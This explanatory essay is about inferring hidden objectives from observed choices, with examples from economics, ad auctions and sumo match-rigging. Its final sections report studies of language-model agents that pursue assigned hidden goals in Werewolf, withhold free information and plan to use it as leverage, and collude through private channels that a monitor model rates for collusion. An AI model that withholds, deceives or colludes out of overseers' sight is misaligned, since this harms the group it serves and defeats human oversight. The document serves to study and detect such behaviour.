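In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) call inferring players' objectives from their behaviour the inverse equilibrium problem. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) defines an *inverse game* as a game without its payoff functions, together with the strategies the players used. A solution is a set of payoff functions that makes those strategies a Nash equilibrium.

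### What each choice rules out

Suppose an observer knows u and sees a player choose a while the others choose s. If a was the player's private best response, then v(a, s) is at least v(b, s) for every other action b. Since v = u + h, this means

h(a, s) − h(b, s) ≥ u(b, s) − u(a, s)

There is one such inequality for every alternative action. The lower bound that public regret sets on the hidden difference is the inequality for the public best response. The other inequalities limit the rest of h. When firm 1 produces 5/12 and firm 2 produces 1/4, for example, the observer can conclude:

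| Alternative output for firm 1 | Hidden reward there, compared with the reward at 5/12 |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | At least 0.042 lower |
| 1/3 | At least 0.031 lower |
| 1/2 | At most 0.052 higher |

Choices made in different circumstances narrow the possibilities further. Suppose firm 1 again has two machines, each producing 1/4, and the observer knows that the hidden buyer pays a constant rate per unit. If firm 1 correctly predicts firm 2's output, q2, it gains from running the second machine when the rate is above 1/8 + q2. If firm 1 runs both machines when firm 2 produces 1/4, the observer can infer that the rate is at least 3/8. If it runs only one when firm 2 produces 1/2, the rate is at most 5/8. Observing firm 1's choices when firm 2 produces amounts between 1/4 and 1/2 would narrow this range around the actual rate of 1/2.

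This works only because the observer knows that the rate is constant. Otherwise, the second observation would restrict only the rewards available when firm 2 produces 1/2. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* describes a common approach, which it credits to Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2015) among others. The observer assumes a payoff formula with unknown numbers and looks for values that make the observed play an equilibrium. However, a wrong formula can fit perfectly. If the buyer had paid a fixed sum for producing exactly 5/12, an observer who assumed a constant rate would wrongly infer a rate of 1/2.

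### Too many answers, or none

In *Computational Rationalization*, a longer version of the earlier paper, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013) point out that a payoff of zero for every outcome fits any behaviour, because every action is then a best response. Ruling that one out still leaves many other possible payoffs, including some that no behaviour can tell apart.

There may also be no constant rate that fits the observed choices. If firm 1 ran one machine when firm 2 produced 1/4 and two when firm 2 produced 1/2, the rate would have to be both at most 3/8 and at least 5/8. This can happen because real players make mistakes or because the observer's model of their game is too simple.

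Waugh and colleagues assume that a player's payoff is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as travel time and fuel use, with unknown weights. They then look for a prediction of behaviour that has no more regret than the observed behaviour, whatever the weights, so they don't have to choose a single payoff function. If several predictions qualify, they choose the most random one because it assumes the least beyond the evidence.

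A test of the method used seven simulated drivers, each choosing one of four routes home. The drivers cared mainly about time and a little about fuel. With 16 observations, the method predicted the drivers' choices almost as well as it ever would. Counting how often each combination of routes occurred took about 10,000 observations to predict them better. The method also outperformed a standard statistical classifier in four altered versions of the game, including one with an extra highway.

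Firm 2 could use such a method to forecast firm 1's output without knowing firm 1's objective, but a good forecast would not establish whether firm 1 has a secret contract. Researchers can check inferred payoffs directly only in games whose payoffs they already know, so *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) tests its estimates on artificial games.

### Players who are still learning

Equilibrium is a strong assumption about players who are still adjusting to one another. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) assume only that a player has low regret for not having used the best fixed action. They study advertisers who bid for places beside search results and pay when someone clicks. The observer sees the bids, clicks and costs, but not w, the value of a click to the advertiser.

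Suppose a different fixed bid would have brought P more clicks at an extra cost of C. If the advertiser's regret is at most ε, then

w·P − C ≤ ε

Suppose an advertiser gets 100 clicks a day for $50. A higher fixed bid would have brought 20 more clicks for another $20, so if the advertiser has no regret, a click is worth at most $1 to it. A lower bid would have lost 20 clicks and saved $14, so a click is worth at least $0.70. Allowing a regret of $2 a day puts the value between $0.60 and $1.10.

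Sometimes no value per click is consistent with zero regret. If the 20 extra clicks had cost only $12, a click would have to be worth at most $0.60 and at least $0.70. Allowing a regret of $1 a day removes the contradiction and gives a value of $0.65. Nekipelov and colleagues similarly obtain single estimates by using the smallest proportional regret that fits the data.

"Econometrics for Learning Agents" applied its method to a week of data from nine Bing advertiser accounts that changed their bids often. In each account, the bids for almost 30% of the advertisements were consistent with some value and practically no regret. For the rest, the smallest regret consistent with the bids was spread roughly evenly between 0 and 40%, which suggests that the advertisers were still learning how to bid. On average, they bid about 60% of their estimated value.

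These estimates assume that the value of a click stayed the same all week and that advertisers cared only about the value of their clicks minus the cost. If an advertiser also wanted to push a rival down the page, that motive could appear in the estimates as a higher value per click or as regret.

### A wider game, or a mistake

In *Nested Games* (1990), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that when a player's choice looks poor, the observer may be looking at only one of several games the player is involved in, and the choice may be the best one across all of them. In one of his cases, activists in Britain's Labour Party replaced moderate members of parliament with more radical candidates, at the risk of losing the seat. This seems self-defeating if only the next election counts, but it also gives other members of parliament a reason to listen to their activists.

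Ahuja's firm fits the rule, since it gives up profit in the open market to earn more in a hidden one. But some hidden payoff could justify any choice, so the observer needs to weigh other explanations too. The player may have made an error or lacked relevant information, or the observer may have the wrong public payoff.

Sometimes the choice itself excludes some of these. Suppose firm 2 produces 1/4 and the observer knows how price depends on output:

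| Firm 1's output | Could firm 1 have misjudged firm 2's output? | Could firm 1's costs be lower than announced? | Could there be a hidden reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Yes, if it expected 0.10 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.35 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5/12 | No | No | Yes |

At the announced costs, firm 1 would not gain from producing more than 1/3, whatever it believes about firm 2. Above 3/8, extra output reduces firm 1's revenue, so it would produce no more than that even if it had no production costs.

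An output of 5/12 doesn't prove that there is a contract. Firm 1 may have overestimated demand, counted on a subsidy that doesn't exist or set a machine wrongly. Repetition helps separate these cases. A random slip is unlikely to recur in the same direction, and a firm that overestimates demand will see that the price is lower than it expected. Finding circumstances in which the explanations predict different behaviour helps even more. For example, if the hidden market moves away, a firm with Ahuja's contract should go back to 1/4, while a firm with misstated costs should not.

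### Sumo wrestlers who need one more win

Duggan and Levitt (2002), in *Winning Isn't Everything*, used this approach to look for rigged matches in professional sumo. Each top wrestler has 15 bouts in a tournament. Those with at least eight wins move up the rankings, and the rest move down. An ordinary win is worth about three places, but the eighth is worth about 11. Duggan and Levitt estimate that each place is worth an average of $3,000 a year.

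A wrestler who enters the last day with seven wins and seven losses has about $33,000 at stake. An opponent who already has eight wins gives up only about $10,000 by losing. Both are supposed to be trying to win, so the opponent would need a hidden reward of at least $10,000 to lose on purpose. The first wrestler could pay that and still gain.

Duggan and Levitt examined about 32,000 bouts from January 1989 to January 2000. If every bout had been an even contest, 19.6% of wrestlers would have finished with seven wins and another 19.6% with eight. The actual shares were 12.2% and 26.0%. The next table covers bouts in which only one wrestler was on the margin of an eighth win, meaning that he could still finish with either fewer than eight wins or at least eight.

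| Day of the tournament | Expected win rate of the wrestler on the margin | Actual win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 50% | 54% |
| 13 | 50% | 60% |
| 14 | 50% | 65% |
| 15 | 50% | 74% |

The excess on the last day is still about 25 percentage points after adjusting for the wrestlers' ranks and identities. If rigging accounts for all of it, about half of these last-day bouts were rigged, since the wrestler on the margin would then win all of the rigged bouts and half of the others, or 75% in total.

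But a wrestler who badly needs a win may try harder, so Duggan and Levitt looked at the next match between the same two wrestlers. A wrestler who had won on the margin then won about 10 percentage points less often than in the surrounding matches against that opponent. By the meeting after that, his results were back to normal. Wrestlers who had lost on the margin showed no such dip. Returning a favour would explain the dip, while extra effort in the earlier match would not. The returned favours were too small to compensate fully for the original losses, so Duggan and Levitt suspect that wrestlers also paid each other cash, though they had no data on payments.

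Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 wrestlers as corrupt and 14 as clean. When two of the supposedly corrupt wrestlers met, the one on the margin won 26 percentage points more often than usual. In bouts that involved a supposedly clean wrestler, being on the margin made no statistically significant difference. The excess also disappeared in three tournaments held during media scrutiny of match-rigging, although the wrestlers had as much reason as ever to try hard.

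Agreements seem to have extended beyond individual wrestlers to their stables, the groups in which they live and train. If wrestlers on the margin did unusually well in other bouts between two stables, a wrestler on the margin also tended to do well in the current bout between them, whichever stable needed the win.

Some other checks were less decisive. The excess disappeared when the opponent was competing for a prize, but such an opponent also has a reason to try harder. Wrestlers who met more often should have found it easier to cooperate, but the data showed no such effect. Duggan and Levitt also considered altruism, which would make the hidden motive sympathy rather than payment, but thought it unlikely because losing was so expensive.

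Direct evidence came in February 2011, when text messages that police had seized during a gambling investigation proved that some wrestlers had rigged matches. Hori and Iwamoto reproduced the earlier pattern in *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo* (2012) and extended the data to July 2012. They found that the excess was generally less than half its former size between 2000 and the scandal, and they could no longer detect it afterwards. The 23 people whom the sumo association punished had, on average, been more involved in suspicious results than others.

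Hori and Iwamoto also studied trainees, who fight only seven bouts per tournament and need four wins to move up. The fourth win matters for their ranking too, but trainees on the margin won no more often than expected. They have little money to buy wins and rarely meet the same opponent in the next tournament, so they cannot easily trade favours. This is further evidence against extra effort as the main explanation, although a win is also worth less money to a trainee. Hori and Iwamoto caution that their method can't distinguish an end to rigging from rigging that has become harder to detect.

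### AI agents with a known hidden objective

Researchers had to infer sumo wrestlers' objectives from match results, but in experiments with AI agents they can assign an objective and then measure how clearly it shows in the agents' behaviour. These agents run on large language models, AI systems that read and write text.

*Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon et al., 2026) uses the game Werewolf, in which a village team of six plays against two werewolves without knowing who they are. Each night, the werewolves eliminate a player, a "Seer" learns another player's role and a "Doctor" protects someone. Each day, the players talk and then vote to remove a player. The village wins if it removes both werewolves before there are as many werewolves as villagers left.

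In each game, at most one player had an objective that differed from its team's. An "individualistic" player's objective was only to survive, and a "malevolent" player's was for the opposing team to win. The researchers tested Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini, running 30 games for each combination of model, role and objective.

The village won about 71% of games when all players had their normal objectives. One individualistic player on the village team lowered the team's win rate by an average of 14 percentage points, though the effect was statistically significant in only a few combinations. A malevolent player on the team was clearly more harmful, lowering the win rate by as much as 57 points when playing the Seer.

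Private actions revealed a good deal about the objective. The table shows how often the Doctor protected itself:

| Doctor's objective | Qwen | Gemma | GPT-5 mini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the village win | 5.7% | 15.3% | 9.1% | 13.6% |
| Survive | 38.0% | 70.3% | 23.7% | 33.3% |
| Help the werewolves win | 17.1% | 59.7% | 16.2% | 21.0% |

Suppose an observer thinks a Doctor is equally likely to want a village win or its own survival. If the observer learns that the Doctor protected itself on a randomly chosen night, the probability that it wants only to survive rises to 87% for Qwen and 71% for Llama.

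Public talk was much less informative. When Fauchard and colleagues used software to group similar statements, those made under different objectives largely overlapped, whereas the agents' private reasoning formed distinct groups. The statements still differed slightly. Doctors who wanted the village to win mentioned their role or whom they had protected in 44% of their statements, compared with 34% for those who wanted only to survive. If the two objectives were equally likely beforehand, one statement that mentioned neither would raise the probability of the survival objective only to 54%.

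The other players saw the discussion but not the night actions, and they rarely noticed anything. Malevolent agents voted very differently from normal ones, but the other players voted against them about as often as before. Even when the researchers regularly asked players whether someone might have a different objective, the players mostly could not say who it was.

### Withholding information that costs nothing to share

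In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether agents given only the group's objective acted on it. Ten copies of the same model played for 20 rounds, with instructions to maximise the group's total revenue. Each task required four pieces of information, mostly held by other agents, and earned $10,000 for the agent that completed it. Sending information cost the sender nothing and earned it nothing.

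An agent interested only in its own revenue would be indifferent between sending and withholding, so either choice fits that objective. Withholding doesn't fit the group's objective, unless the agent has misunderstood the task or carried it out badly. To separate unwillingness from incompetence, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. They measured output as a percentage of what a simple cooperative program achieved:

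| Model | Agents do everything | Requests automated | Sending automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The o3 agents reached 95% when software sent the information for them, which shows they could do the work. They reached 15% when they only had to answer requests, so their main failing was in sharing. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, by contrast, shared readily but were poor at requesting information or completing tasks.

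The o3-mini results are harder to interpret because automating the requests seems to have changed how the agents behaved. They answered 95% of requests when they did everything themselves, but output fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests. The automated test therefore can't show why they originally fell short.

Yadav and colleagues then paid agents $1,000 for each piece of information they sent. An agent that cared only about its own revenue should send everything it is asked for. o3's output nearly tripled but reached only about 49% of the maximum, so indifference explains at most part of its shortfall. In the original game, 39% of o3's private reasoning entries included explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers note that such reasoning may justify a choice rather than cause it. All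 eight models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

### Regret among agents with a private channel

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared agents' messages with the regret from their actions. The agents worked together on tasks such as scheduling meetings, assigning software jobs, and moving patients and supplies between hospitals. Each agent received credit for part of the group's reward, and the researchers used this credit to calculate the agent's public regret.

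Two agents formed a coalition and could exchange messages on a private channel. The *coalition advantage* is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the coalition. A separate model, GPT-5.4, read the messages and rated the signs of collusion from 0 to 5. The researchers compared the results for 19 models with games that had no private channel:

| Coalition's instructions | Models with a higher coalition advantage | Models whose message rating rose by at least 1 |
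|---|---|---|
| Maximise the whole group's reward | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Maximise the coalition's reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The table counts any increase in advantage, however small, whereas the message rating had to rise by a full point to count. This difference may explain why actions seem to show more collusion than messages do with ordinary instructions. If the private channel had no effect and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more of the 19 would rise about a third of the time, and 15 or more would rise about 1% of the time. These counts are therefore much stronger evidence for an effect of the coalition's instructions than for an effect of the private channel alone. The channel also gave the two agents more opportunity to coordinate, and the experiment couldn't separate the effect of that opportunity from the effect of secrecy.

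The models with the most suspicious messages were not the ones whose coalitions gained most. The two measures were slightly negatively correlated (−0.24 with ordinary instructions and −0.14 with coalition instructions). Some agents used their messages to plan collusion but then often chose ordinary actions.

In the hospital task, how visible an objective was in the results also depended on what the agents controlled. Some coalitions had instructions to reduce the whole group's reward, even if that lowered their own. When such a coalition included the agent in charge of shared supplies, the group's regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30, on a scale where 0 is the best possible result. Coalitions of ordinary departments could do less damage. With the model Kimi K2, the group's regret under such a coalition was only 0.07, no higher than in some games where every agent was trying to help.
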